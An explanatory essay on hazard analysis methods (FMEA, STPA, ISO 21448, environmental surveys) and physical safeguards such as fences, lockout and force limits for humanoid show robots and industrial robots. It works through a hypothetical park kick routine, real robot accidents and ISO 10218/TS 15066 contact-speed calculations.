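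Assessors rarely look for hazards in situations that the limits rule out, so a careless limit can lead them to miss one. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, set limits for software that plans a car's path on German motorways. The air temperature must be between −20 and +50 °C, the wind must be below force 8, and the car may drive at up to 130 km/h. There must also be no pedestrians or cyclists, and all vehicles must drive forwards only. These last two limits depend on how other people behave, and drivers do get out of broken-down cars on motorways and sometimes drive the wrong way. Such limits are predictions, so assessors should ask what the car will do when they turn out to be false.

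Suppose a park is planning a show like the one in Urumqi. A humanoid robot the size of a G1 will run a 90-second script of punches and turns, with a spinning kick about 40 seconds in. The robot cannot detect people. An operator will start the script from a handheld controller with an emergency stop, an attendant will watch the crowd, and a rope on posts will separate families from the stage.

Assessors who write "spectators stay behind the rope" as a limit of use will probably never assess the kick as a danger to children. They would put the kick near the top of their list if they treated a child crossing the rope as foreseeable misuse. The standard allows either assessment, so the result depends on what the assessors thought of.

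Lee and colleagues examined three assessments from large Korean electronics manufacturers, which give some idea of the hazards assessors think of in practice. The first, for a robot that assembles camera modules for phones, listed 27 hazards, of which 21 were mechanical, four electrical and two ergonomic. The second, for a robot serving a machine that shapes metal with electric sparks, listed ten. The third, for installing a robot that flips glass panels, listed 33. Of these 70 hazards, 46 were mechanical. None concerned personal factors such as a worker's haste, habits or beliefs about what the robot would do next, even though two of the assessments used a Korean method with four headings, the first of which is "Man".

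This is evidence that assessors can leave out people's behaviour even when a form prompts them to consider it, but three assessments are too few to show how often they do. Lee and colleagues attribute Korea's 30 to 40 robot accidents a year to such omissions, but they do not connect any of the three assessments to an accident. They also write that all three assessments left out job-related factors such as the organisation of work, which is a slight overstatement because the spark-machining assessment included four managerial hazards.

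### Why failure analysis passes over the kick

Many engineers would use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to make the list more systematic. A team goes through the machine part by part, asks how each part can fail, and records the effects and their severity in a table. For the show robot, the table would include a hip motor that stalls mid-kick, a joint sensor that drifts and a battery that runs low. Any of these could make the robot fall on someone, so the analysis is worth doing.

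However, a hip motor that swings the leg exactly as commanded has not failed, so the table has no row for it. The team could fill in the table correctly for every part of the robot and still leave out the Urumqi accident.

An FMEA can include people as well as machine parts. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes its use on a remotely steered rescue robot. The table had rows for an operator who has lost track of the situation and a rescuer outside the field of view, as well as for a camera that does not work. The park could likewise add a row for an attendant who fails to hold back a child, but only if holding back children was already one of the attendant's tasks. Engineers use FMEA to look for departures from a plan, so it is little help when the plan leaves something out.

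### STPA and the commands that working parts obey

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of parts. Even without a fault, an accident can happen because a person or a computer gives a command at the wrong moment or fails to give one that the situation needs. The analysis has four steps.

The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the show, the loss is an injury to a person, and one hazard is the robot's leg moving fast while somebody is within its reach.

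They then draw the control structure, a diagram of what each person or device controls and what information comes back. In the park, the operator can start the script and stop the robot, and the attendant can ask people to move back. The robot's controller sends commands to the motors and receives joint angles and balance readings. The diagram already shows that the controller sets the timing of the kick without any information about people. The operator and attendant can see the people, but they can only delay the kick by stopping the whole performance.

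In the third step, the analysts take each command in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from the show |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that the situation needs | The operator does not press the stop when a child ducks under the rope |
| Someone or something gives a command that is unsafe in the situation | The controller commands the kick while a child is within reach |
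| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator starts the script before the attendant has moved the crowd back |
| The command ends too soon or continues too long | The attendant stops holding people back when they applaud, but the robot still has one turn to make |

Finally, they write causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The operator might miss the child because they are watching the robot's feet in case it falls. The robot's body might hide the child from view. The operator might believe that the robot stops for people by itself. Or they might press the button promptly and still be too late, because the kick is over in a moment. A reminder to pay attention would help only in the first case.

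The scenarios lead to requirements that an FMEA of the robot's parts would not have produced. The script should pause before the kick, in a stance the robot can hold, and continue only while the attendant holds down a button to confirm that the space is clear. The operator should be unable to start the script without the same confirmation. The attendant should keep people back until the motors are off, and the crew's training should make clear that the robot cannot detect anyone.

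STPA helps analysts trace the causes of hazards, but it depends heavily on its first step, in which they supply the hazards themselves. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, tried it on a driverless car and stress that it does little to find hazards. They took a single hazard, the car coming too close to a pedestrian, and named two kinds of behaviour that could produce it: failing to brake to a standstill, and steering out of the lane towards someone nearby. From these they derived 14 unsafe control actions. If they had missed one of the two behaviours, they would also have missed the unsafe control actions behind it.

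The same could happen in the park. If the analysts list only the moving leg as a hazard, they will not examine what happens if the robot topples into the front row, or if a child puts a finger into its knee joint while posing for a photograph. Graubohm and colleagues also agree with earlier critics that STPA offers little guidance on drawing the control structure or deriving the scenarios. They think this makes the method harder to use, but still usable. Because of this lack of guidance, two teams analysing the same robot would probably produce different lists.

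### ISO 21448 and the search for triggering conditions

Graubohm and colleagues used STPA to carry out part of ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for dangers that arise without a malfunction. The standard suggests STPA as one of several ways to find triggering conditions. The standard itself provides a causal chain to guide analysts' search and a way to sort the situations they find.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) describe in *STEAM & MoSAFE* how a triggering condition can activate a specification failure or a performance insufficiency, which makes the vehicle behave hazardously. This causes harm only if somebody is in the way and nobody manages to avoid the collision. For example, a car's object detector might miss an obstacle because the weather is bad or the obstacle looks unusual. If the detector misses it in one camera frame, the car can make up for the delay by braking harder. If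 it keeps missing the obstacle as the car approaches, the car may hit it. Analysts therefore have to work out whether an error can occur and how long it must last to become dangerous.

Two such chains could occur at the park. In one, the script contains no rule about people, a child crosses the rope after 39 seconds, and the robot's kick hits the child. In the other, everyone stays behind the rope. The robot's balance control keeps it upright but lets it drift a little with every turn. On wet paving it drifts further than in rehearsal, so the kick passes over the rope and hits a child in the front row. The cause this time is a performance insufficiency, and the triggering condition is the rain.

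The second chain yields requirements that the STPA example did not. The crew should run the script only on surfaces where they have rehearsed it, the robot should stop if it strays more than a set distance from its starting mark, and the rope should stand far enough back to allow for the drift. An analyst could have reached the same requirements through STPA by asking why a correct command might produce the wrong movement. But ISO 21448 prompts analysts to ask about weather, surfaces and light, because these are the usual causes of poor sensor performance in cars.

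The standard is hard to apply to a scripted robot in one respect. Czarnecki and Kuwajima require a triggering condition to affect the system's inputs. Under that requirement, the child who crosses the rope is not a trigger, because the robot has no sensor that could register the child and would have kicked anyway. For a robot that cannot sense people, it is more useful to count the child as a trigger all the same, because otherwise the list of triggers could omit the most important circumstance in the analysis.

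The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains how the resulting areas guide the work.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the robot performs on dry paving with everyone out of reach | Area 2: a child crosses the rope just before the kick |
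| Unknown | Area 4: a pigeon lands on the stage and flies off, which nobody had considered | Area 3: the robot drifts on wet paving, before anyone has tried it in the rain |

Developers try to discover the scenarios in area 3, and each one they find moves into area 2. They then change the design or narrow the limits of use until those scenarios are no longer hazardous and belong in area 1. The process continues after the product enters use, so a near miss at one park should become a known scenario for every other park with the same script.

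Developers still have to come up with the scenarios from imagination, testing or experience. The standard also deals only with how a system behaves while doing its job, so it does not cover the finger in the knee joint after the show, when the robot is standing still.

### Surveying what is around the robot

Engineers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory arrived at a third method after an existing one proved inadequate. In six sessions between April and June 2011, they analysed the design of a robot waiter that would fetch drinks. They used the SHARD guide words, which prompt a team to ask what happens if the robot fails to do something, does it when it shouldn't, does it early or late, or gets a value wrong. The engineers found many internal errors this way, such as a gripper that doesn't hold a cup firmly enough.

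But the team kept digressing to discuss what might be near the robot, which the guide words did not cover. A robot waiter that crosses the room too fast does little harm if it hits a chair but could seriously injure a child, whether a motor fault or the control system caused the speed. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that a set of guide words can look so complete that a manufacturer believes the hazard assessment is complete too.

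They concluded that they had analysed only the robot's mission tasks, the steps of its job. A robot in a café also has to deal with everything else that happens there, and they came to think these non-mission tasks may make up most of what it has to do. In their terms, an automatic machine handles only mission tasks, so people must keep everything else away from it, as on a driverless railway, or supervise it. An autonomous machine has to manage alone in surroundings that nobody has prepared. By this definition the show robot is an automatic machine, but the park has put it in a place that calls for an autonomous one and relies on a rope and two busy members of staff to compensate.

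In the Bristol method, environmental survey hazard analysis, a team goes through the robot's surroundings using a fixed set of categories:

- Features of the place itself, such as areas, surfaces, doors, light and weather.
- Obstacles and simple objects, which the team sorts by whether the robot would perceive them as a point, a line, a surface or a solid. Solid objects may be fixed, movable or already moving.
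- Agents, which move with a purpose. These are automatic machines, other robots, animals and people.

For each item, the team writes down how the robot would normally interact with it, how that could go wrong, what the consequence would be and what measure would help. The team might ask, for example, whether the robot could interact with the item too little, too much or not at all.

In the park, the first category includes the wet paving, a slope, and low sun in the operator's eyes. The second includes the rope, which could catch the robot's foot, and a ball that rolls on to the stage with a child running after it. The third includes dogs, parents who step over the rope to take a picture, and children who copy the robot's kicks beside it. It also includes the crowd that gathers after the show, when someone could get a finger caught in the robot's knee joint. The survey therefore leads to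 requirements for times when the robot is not performing. Staff should switch off the motors before anyone poses with it, cover the gaps in its joints, and carry it to and from the stage by a route that avoids the crowd.

A survey reveals little about timing, so it would not show that the danger peaks 40 seconds into the script. It would also miss the operator's mistaken belief that the robot will stop by itself. Dogramadzi and colleagues intend the survey to come before an analysis of the robot's internal failures. It would work just as well before STPA, because STPA starts from a list of hazards and a walk around the site is a good way to get one.

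### How well the methods do

Users of each of the three methods report that it is helpful, but there is little evidence of how many hazards the methods reveal that people would otherwise have missed.

The Bristol team tried the survey at a workshop in September 2011. A group of four spent less than two hours on the robot waiter and noted, for example, that it might slip on spilt water or fall at a doorstep. They produced many safety requirements, but they needed help from the method's inventors and ignored one column of the worksheet. One session became "a little chaotic". Participants said the survey made them consider issues they might not have thought of before. The researchers struggled with the rescue robot because none of them knew enough about search and rescue to be confident about the hazards.

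The most extensive trial was a master's student's analysis of a robot that guides residents around a care home. The student listed the robot's surroundings by brainstorming, without surveying a care home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues say the list would not be good enough for a commercial product. Even so, it included children playing with the robot, as deliberate but non-malicious misuse, and a similar list for the Urumqi show would have included children like the boy there.

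These trials show that people can use the survey and that it directs their attention outwards. Nobody compared it with an ordinary discussion among people who know the place, so the trials do not show whether it works better.

Researchers at the University of York are developing MammoBot, a two-armed robot for breast X-rays. Some patients lack the upper-body strength to hold the position needed for a clear image, and radiographers can't hold them because of the radiation. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) mapped the procedure with radiographers, roboticists and patient representatives, then analysed it with SHARD and STPA. Many of the hazards they found came from mismatched timing, actions taken too early and misunderstandings of what the system was doing, rather than from failed components.

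This can happen at the end of a session. After the last image, the arms become less rigid to make the patient more comfortable, and the staff take over a few seconds later. If the arms relax before anyone has hold of a patient who cannot support herself, she may slump or fall even though every motor has worked correctly. The team turned its findings into requirements that rely less on people judging the timing correctly.

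The York result fits Leveson's argument that working parts can be dangerous in combination, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. SHARD and STPA both prompt analysts to consider actions that come too early or too late, so the team was likely to find hazards of that kind. A team using FMEA on the same design would have identified more component failures. The hazards are also predictions about a prototype, and nobody yet knows which of them would injure patients.

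Stefanakos and colleagues write that engineers often regard STPA as covering everything that failure-based methods find and more. That is plausible in principle, because an STPA causal scenario can include a broken sensor as one reason for an unsafe command. But a team using STPA might not list every broken sensor, because STPA doesn't take them through the parts one at a time as FMEA does. The York team did not run FMEA alongside its own analysis, so its study can't show whether STPA finds everything FMEA would. A fair test would give two equally experienced teams the same design and the same number of hours, then compare their lists with what went wrong in later trials. Until someone has done this for robots, it makes sense to use FMEA for the parts and one of the other methods for everything else.

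Who takes part may matter as much as which method they use. The Korean firms had a heading for human factors but listed no psychological hazards under it, and the Bristol researchers had a careful checklist but got stuck because they lacked a rescuer. The York team consulted the Spinal Injuries Association, a charity whose members know what it is like to be unable to sit up without help. The park would benefit from including someone who has spent a summer watching children at a rope.

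### Hazards that nobody has thought of

One objection to all these methods is that people can list only what occurs to them. The Bristol categories are logically complete, because everything in a robot's surroundings is either part of the background or an object, and every object has some shape. But a designer can consider the category of moving solid objects without thinking of a football. Dogramadzi and colleagues accept much of this. They write that as a robot takes on more tasks in more places, the number of possible encounters grows so quickly that listing them by hand becomes prohibitively expensive, and that designers of such robots could no longer credibly claim to have found every reasonably foreseeable hazard.

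The objection is correct, but it has little bearing on the accidents at robot shows so far. Often a team doesn't know about a hazard that others already know well. Seven months before the robot in Urumqi kicked the boy, a robot of the same make kicked a girl in the face in Xiangyang. After that, a child within reach of a kicking humanoid was in area 3 only for people who had not heard about the Xiangyang accident. Reading other people's accident reports is a way to shrink that area with little effort and no special method.

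Developers can use a computer to search for dangers that nobody knows about yet. Hodge and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles around a circular room while avoiding obstacles. One language model wrote layouts for the room and another criticised them. After each simulation, the software prompted for variations on the layout if it had caused trouble, or for something new if it hadn't. The system ran on a laptop. The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones, running the robot 50 times in each layout.

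The robot failed more often in the AI-written layouts and hit more obstacles. The two worst cases both had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. In one such layout the robot had 144 collisions over its 50 runs. Developers who follow ISO 21448 are supposed to look for this kind of triggering condition. But the researchers had helped the model find it by asking for complex obstacle patterns aimed at likely weaknesses, and they mention dense clusters as an example of what someone might request in a prompt.

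The higher failure rate may partly reflect more crowded rooms rather than clever searching. The language model usually used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, whereas the random layouts varied in both. Random layouts that always contained ten obstacles would have made a fairer comparison. The AI-written layouts also covered less of the range of possible layouts than the random ones, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both. The room contained no people, and nothing in it moved except the robot. The researchers add that they have no absolute measure of coverage, so they cannot tell how many hazardous layouts remain undiscovered.

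A park could use a language model more simply by asking it for fifty ways a child might end up beside the robot. Most of the suggestions would be obvious or silly, but the list would be useful if it included even one that the crew had missed. Simulating a crowd would be harder, because the simulated children would do only what a person or a model had imagined.

Designers can also protect people from hazards they have not identified. A requirement to pause the script when a child crosses the rope deals with one known scenario. A solid barrier beyond the robot's reach protects the child, as well as a dog, a parent taking a photograph or anyone else the designers did not anticipate, provided that the robot cannot drift or fall past it.

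## Choosing how to protect people, from fences to limits on force

A solid barrier protects people, but it also keeps them from working with the robot. People have to load, unjam and repair most machines, and some robots are useful only because a person can stand next to them. Designers therefore need several kinds of protection, and safety engineering sets the order in which to try them.

### Design first, warnings last

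Designers should first remove or reduce the hazard by changing the machine or what it does. If a hazard remains, they should put guards or protective devices between it and people. Warnings, training and written procedures come last. In its technical manual on industrial robots, based on a 2012 US standard, OSHA assigns most of this work to the manufacturer and the integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a working installation. The employer mainly provides procedures, supervision and training.

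Safety engineers prefer removing a hazard to putting up a barrier, and a barrier to a warning, because each successive measure depends on more going right at the moment of danger. If a programmer removes a spinning kick from a robot's script, nobody has to do anything during the show to prevent that kick from hurting someone. A barrier works as long as it stands and nobody climbs it. A warning works only if each person hears, understands and obeys it, and some children in the front row at a robot show may be too young to do that.

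The limits of warnings matter most with a scripted robot, because it cannot compensate for anyone's mistake. If a visitor ignores a sign, a robot that can detect people may still stop, but a scripted robot will kick anyway. Safety then depends on staff and spectators noticing the danger, and a warning only gives them more to notice.

The crew of a show robot could replace the kick with a slower move, shorten the swing or pad the feet. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes tests of padding for humanoids in which a five-kilogram weight falls one metre onto the material. People come to see the kick, so weakening or removing it is a real loss, and a venue that won't accept that loss needs a proper guard.

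The rope on posts in the park example is closer to a sign than to a fence. OSHA classes rope and chain barriers as "awareness devices", along with signs, horns and flashing lights, and describes them as an addition to other safeguards.

### A guard with gaps at both ends

A robot can also kill someone even when it has a guard, an interlock and a trained operator. The first robot-related death that US health officials documented happened at a Michigan die-casting plant in July 1984. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the investigation.

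The robot took castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a quench tank and put them into a trim press. The cycle had 27 steps and lasted about a minute. Horizontal safety rails with an interlocked gate ran along two sides of the robot's working area. But they left a 32-inch (81 cm) gap between the gate and the die-casting machine, and a 19-inch (48 cm) gap between the far end of the rail and the press. An adult could walk through the first gap without touching the gate, and could also climb over or through the rails.

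A 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience entered the robot's work area while it was running. He had an air hose with him, so he may have wanted to clear scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel post. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, because its programme was still driving it along its path. A worker at the next machine found him after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Colleagues could not free him with the robot's handheld controller and had to fetch another from the plant's second robot. He died five days later.

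The plant had installed the post as a safety measure, to stop the arm if it moved erratically, but the post created the crushing point where a correctly working robot killed a man. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) notes that neither the operator nor his colleagues seem to have recognised this danger. People watch a robot's arm and tend to assume that the area behind it is safe.

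Sanderson and colleagues write that the victim's behaviour may have been the major factor. Three weeks earlier he had finished a week-long training course that included a warning not to enter while the robot was running, and his coworkers had cautioned him too. But they had seen him inside before, so his entry was reasonably foreseeable misuse. The warnings also can't have covered the crushing point, since nobody had recognised it. OSHA's manual lists what appears to be the same accident and gives as possible causes a badly placed post and a perimeter that people could cross without triggering a protective stop. This diagnosis is more useful because both faults also endangered anyone else who walked in.

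After the death, the company replaced the rails with a chain-link fence that closed the gaps. The investigators recommended full enclosure and advised against safety posts. They also suggested software that reverses the robot when it meets an unexpected obstruction, which might have saved the man even with the gaps open. They did not consider fences sufficient on their own, citing a Japanese repairman who climbed over one while the robot was running and died when it pushed him into a grinding machine.

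### Working near a robot that can still move

A fence with an interlocked gate protects people regardless of why the robot moves, but it takes up floor space. Every visit to the machine also interrupts production, which gives workers a reason to bypass the interlock. Where a full fence is impractical, a protective device can cover the opening. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a factory cell in which a Unitree G1 carries small cubes between two workstations. A conveyor encloses most of the cell, and a light curtain monitors the side that operators can reach. The Michigan layout was similar, but its gap was unprotected.

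Fences don't protect people who have to work inside them, so maintenance workers usually rely on lockout. The worker cuts the power, puts a personal padlock on the switch and keeps the key, so nobody else can turn the machine on. OSHA describes a maintenance worker whose hand was struck by an assembly robot after a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, which a padlock would have prevented. The worker also has to deal with stored energy, because a compressed spring or a pressurised cylinder can move an arm after the electricity is off. The main weakness of lockout is that it depends on workers doing it every time.

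Some work, such as teaching the robot a new path, has to be done with the power on. The programmer does this in a slow manual mode, in which no part of the robot may move faster than 250 millimetres per second. The programmer also holds a switch with three positions, and the robot moves only while the switch is in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

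The remaining options let people share the space while the robot is in automatic operation. The simplest is a monitored stop. When a sensor detects someone entering, the robot stops but keeps its motors powered, and a safety function checks that it stays still. It can resume as soon as the area is clear, without anyone pressing a restart button, which saves time and wear. But the person's safety depends on the sensors continuing to detect them. The driverless forklift in Washington State also resumed work by itself while a man was still under its forks.

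With hand guiding, the robot moves only while a worker steers it and keeps a hold-to-run control pressed. This suits jobs such as loading a heavy box onto a lorry, where the robot lifts the box while the worker judges how to move it. But the worker is occupied for the whole movement and may not see a colleague on the far side of the load.

Speed and separation monitoring slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it before they can touch. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) models a version in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed while the warning field is empty and stops when someone enters the protective field. As a person crosses the warning field towards the robot, its speed falls linearly from full speed to zero. If the warning field extends three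 metres from the robot and the protective field extends one metre, the robot runs at half speed when a person is two metres away.

A robot that has to keep its distance from people can continue working while they are far enough away, but this requires space and good detection. The robot can't hand anyone a tool, and it can stop too often. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) attributes unnecessary halts to cautious assumptions, such as that a person always moves at the same speed.

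The last option, power and force limiting, is to let a moving robot work where it may bump into someone, but keep any contact mild. Designers can use a light, weak robot, or limit the speed and force of a stronger one with safety functions. The person can then work beside the robot without a fence, but the robot usually has to move much more slowly than it could. For two common arms, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) calculates permissible speeds of only 0.26 and 0.32 metres per second for contact with a hand. Many installations therefore combine the last two options, so that the robot runs fast until someone comes near, then slows enough to keep any contact mild.

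None of the sharing modes suits the show robot as it stands. It can't stop or slow down for people, and nobody steers it by hand. The remaining options are to put up a barrier or make the kick slow enough to be harmless.

### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1, for manufacturers, covers the robot itself, and Part 2, for integrators, covers the finished installation. ISO published new versions of both in 2025, replacing the 2011 versions.

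The most important change here concerns collaborative robots, or cobots, which manufacturers sell as suitable for working beside people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that under the new standard, "collaborative" can describe only an application, not a robot. A lightweight arm with rounded edges may be harmless when it moves foam blocks but dangerous when it is fitted with a knife. The old label encouraged buyers to believe that buying the arm was enough to ensure safety.

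The limits on contact force used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 of 2016. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO moved its contact limits unchanged into Annex M of Part 2. Engineers still cite ISO/TS 15066, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that it will eventually become a standard of its own.

Part 1 is also much more explicit about safety functions. Machine Design reports that the 2011 version required only a few and the new one requires more than 20. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists further changes, including two classes of robot with different functional safety requirements, a test for the maximum force of Class I robots, and cybersecurity requirements.

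Little of this applies directly to a robot show. According to the summary in ISO (2025), Part 2 excludes service robots that the public can access, and hazards that arise "when the public or non-working adults have access". ISO 10218 did not apply to the park in Urumqi, so the park could not have broken it. ANSI points out that people can still use the standard's safety principles for other robots. The contact limits also provide at least a reference for judging how hard a kick is.

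### How fast may a robot hit someone?

The limits are forces, but a designer has to set a speed, so the standard provides a way to convert a force limit into a speed limit. It treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the part of the robot involved in the impact, the other is the part of the person's body that is hit, and the spring is the soft tissue.

When the robot hits, the tissue compresses until robot and body part are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force is at its highest. The energy that has gone into the tissue by then is ½μv², where v is the speed of impact and μ, the reduced mass, combines the two masses:

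1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot. A spring of stiffness k that is pressing back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

v = F/√(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the values for each part of the body. For the abdomen, the permissible force is 110 newtons, the stiffness 10 newtons per millimetre and the effective mass 40 kg. The 110-newton limit applies to sustained pressure. It doubles to 220 newtons for contact lasting less than half a second, because people tolerate brief loads better.

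Suppose that the effective mass of a show robot's leg is 3 kg, which is an assumption. The reduced mass is then 2.79 kg, and the highest permissible speed is 220/√(2.79 × 10,000), or about 1.3 metres per second. The same leg gives different speeds for other parts of the body:

| Part of the body | Force limit used (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Highest speed for a 3 kg leg (m/s) |
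|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 220 | 10 | 40 | 1.3 |
| Thigh | 440 | 50 | 75 | 1.2 |
| Chest | 280 | 25 | 40 | 1.1 |
| Lower leg | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.2 |

For brief contact, all the force limits double except the one for the face. The face limit is included only for comparison, because under the US version of the specification, designers are to prevent all contact with the face.

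Published foot speeds for robot kicks are hard to find, but the speed can be roughly estimated from geometry. If the foot is half a metre from the spin axis and the robot makes one turn per second, the foot travels at 3.1 metres per second. That is more than twice the limit for the abdomen, and in this model it would produce a force of about 525 newtons. To stay within the limit, the robot would have to take about 2.4 seconds per turn, which is too slow to look much like a kick.

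The result depends heavily on the assumed mass. When nobody has measured the effective mass, the specification allows designers to use half the mass of the moving parts plus any load. In a spinning kick the whole robot moves, and half of a G1's 32 kg is 16 kg, which lowers the limit for the abdomen to 0.65 metres per second. The rule was written for arms bolted to the floor and is probably too strict for a swinging leg, so the true limit likely lies somewhere in between. A kick at 3.1 metres per second exceeds the limit under either assumption.

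The limits mark the point at which contact starts to hurt. Injury generally takes much more force, so exceeding a limit doesn't necessarily injure the person. A kick at more than twice the limit is therefore consistent with the report that the boy in Urumqi was not seriously hurt. But it would be unacceptable even in a factory, where the person near the machine would be a trained adult who had agreed to be there.

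### Where the limits come from, and whom they leave out

These limits rest on little experimental evidence. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe slowly against 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body and recorded when it began to hurt. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports that only the pressure limits come from that study. The limits for blunt contact, such as the 110 newtons for the abdomen, come from a literature survey and are preliminary.

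Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers. To measure pain from impacts, they swung a pendulum at each volunteer, releasing it from slightly further back each time until the volunteer reported slight pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense up before the blow. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so a single limit protects some workers better than others. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports a trial with 37 people and finds considerable variation between its results and earlier ones, which it attributes to differences in how each study made contact with the body.

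The same force hurts more through a narrow edge than through a flat surface, so the specification limits pressure as well as force. A kick with the edge of a hard plastic foot could stay within the force limit but exceed the pressure limit.

No children took part in the Mainz study, and changing only the weight in the formula to a child's gives a misleading result. Reducing the effective mass from 40 kg to 15 kg raises the permissible speed for the abdomen slightly, from 1.3 to 1.4 metres per second, because a lighter body is pushed back more easily. But a child's tissue may well tolerate less force, and a child who is pushed back easily is also more likely to fall.

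The closest evidence on children comes from crash tests. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled robot into a dummy the size of a three- to five-year-old, one metre tall and weighing 15 kg. At 3.1 metres per second, the readings corresponded to a 14% risk of serious head injury. At the same speed, the risk of serious chest injury was 32% with a 60 kg robot and about 50% with a 133 kg robot. At 1.5 metres per second and below, the direct impact posed no significant risk of either injury. Falls were a separate danger, since in 7 of 14 trials the dummy hit the ground hard enough for a probable serious head injury.

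The speed of 3.1 metres per second in these tests matches the estimate for the kick only by coincidence, and the chest figures don't apply to the kick. A 60 kg robot pushes a child much harder than a 3 kg leg does, and in the researchers' simulations the risk fell considerably for robots lighter than 10 kg. The finding about falls is more relevant, since a kick can knock a small child over.

Their simulations also predicted that a blow to the head at only 0.15 metres per second would concuss a child weighing under 18 kg. This prediction is a weak basis for a speed limit, because it is hard to reconcile with the very low head readings in their own crash test at 1.0 metre per second, and it would mean that an ordinary bump against a table is dangerous. Still, nobody has a well-tested figure for how hard a robot may touch a child's head, so the only defensible choice is to keep robots away from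 children's heads.

Factory assessments often leave out the head because an adult's head is rarely in the robot's path. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) finds that a robot's slow-down zone meets the energy limits for hands, arms and torso. To meet the limit for the head as well, the robot would have to slow to about 43% of its normal speed instead of 70%. At a children's show, a robot's kick at the height of an adult's waist would be level with a child's face, so the assumption fails for most of the front row.

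A calculated speed is only a starting point. Before a factory accepts a robot designed for contact, OSHA expects the integrator to measure the force and pressure of each foreseeable collision, using an instrument that stands in for the body part. Even then, two assessors can disagree about which limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) shows that the specification defines brief contact in two ways. One definition depends only on whether the body part can move away, while the other also depends on how long the contact lasts. If a robot briefly taps a hand resting against a table, the force limit under one definition is twice the limit under the other.

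### Operators or barriers at public shows

In the Xiangyang accident, the staff served as the safeguard, and they misjudged the distance while demonstrating the robot to a visiting kindergarten group. 第一财经 (Yicai) reports in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026) that the science museum settled with the girl's parents more than nine months after the injury. The table's limit for a face is 0.2 metres per second, which is too slow for a recognisable kick, so only distance or a barrier could have protected her while the kick stayed in the programme.

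Performers tend to trust the operator. A former member of a robot rental team, whom Yicai calls Li Tian, immediately assumed that human error had caused the Xiangyang injury. He argues that a person controls every robot, and that safety depends on whether that person judges distance well and whether anyone has put up a railing. A quick learner can operate a common model after an hour or two, and needs no licence. Li would like operators to have to qualify, as drone pilots do.

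Relying on trained operators has some merit. An operator can see that a crowd is restless and delay the start, which a script can't do, and a team that performs in a different shopping centre every weekend can't always bring a fence. Better training would probably have helped in Xiangyang, where the mistake was one of judgement.

Zhou Di, a senior engineer on a national panel of technology experts, told Yicai that safety must not depend on people's ability to anticipate danger. He doesn't trust automatic avoidance either, because children run without warning and crowds block a robot's sensors. He wants hard barriers when robots kick or swing their arms, a fixed viewing distance, compulsory limits on torque and range of movement, and an emergency stop within the operator's reach. He says many shows leave the robot at full strength because it looks better.

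An accident in Linyi, Shandong province, in March 2026 supports Zhou. Four humanoids were performing on a stage in a shopping centre. Staff had put up a safety line and repeatedly told people to keep back. A boy crossed the line, and a robot hit him with its leg during a martial-arts sequence. The rental company said the robot could not break off the performance in time once it had received its command. If that is right, even a licensed operator with perfect judgement who saw the boy coming might not have prevented the injury.

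Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area has begun a pilot scheme for more formal supervision of commercial robot performances, according to Yicai, which cites other media. The authorities oversee each show from start to finish, safety officers attend, and fixed venues have electronic fences that keep the robot within its performance area.

An electronic fence of this kind would help prevent accidents like the one in Chengdu, where the robot left its route and walked into a spectator. It would not have helped in Linyi, because the boy had entered the area where the robot was supposed to be. Safety officers would still have to keep children out unless the venue added a physical barrier.

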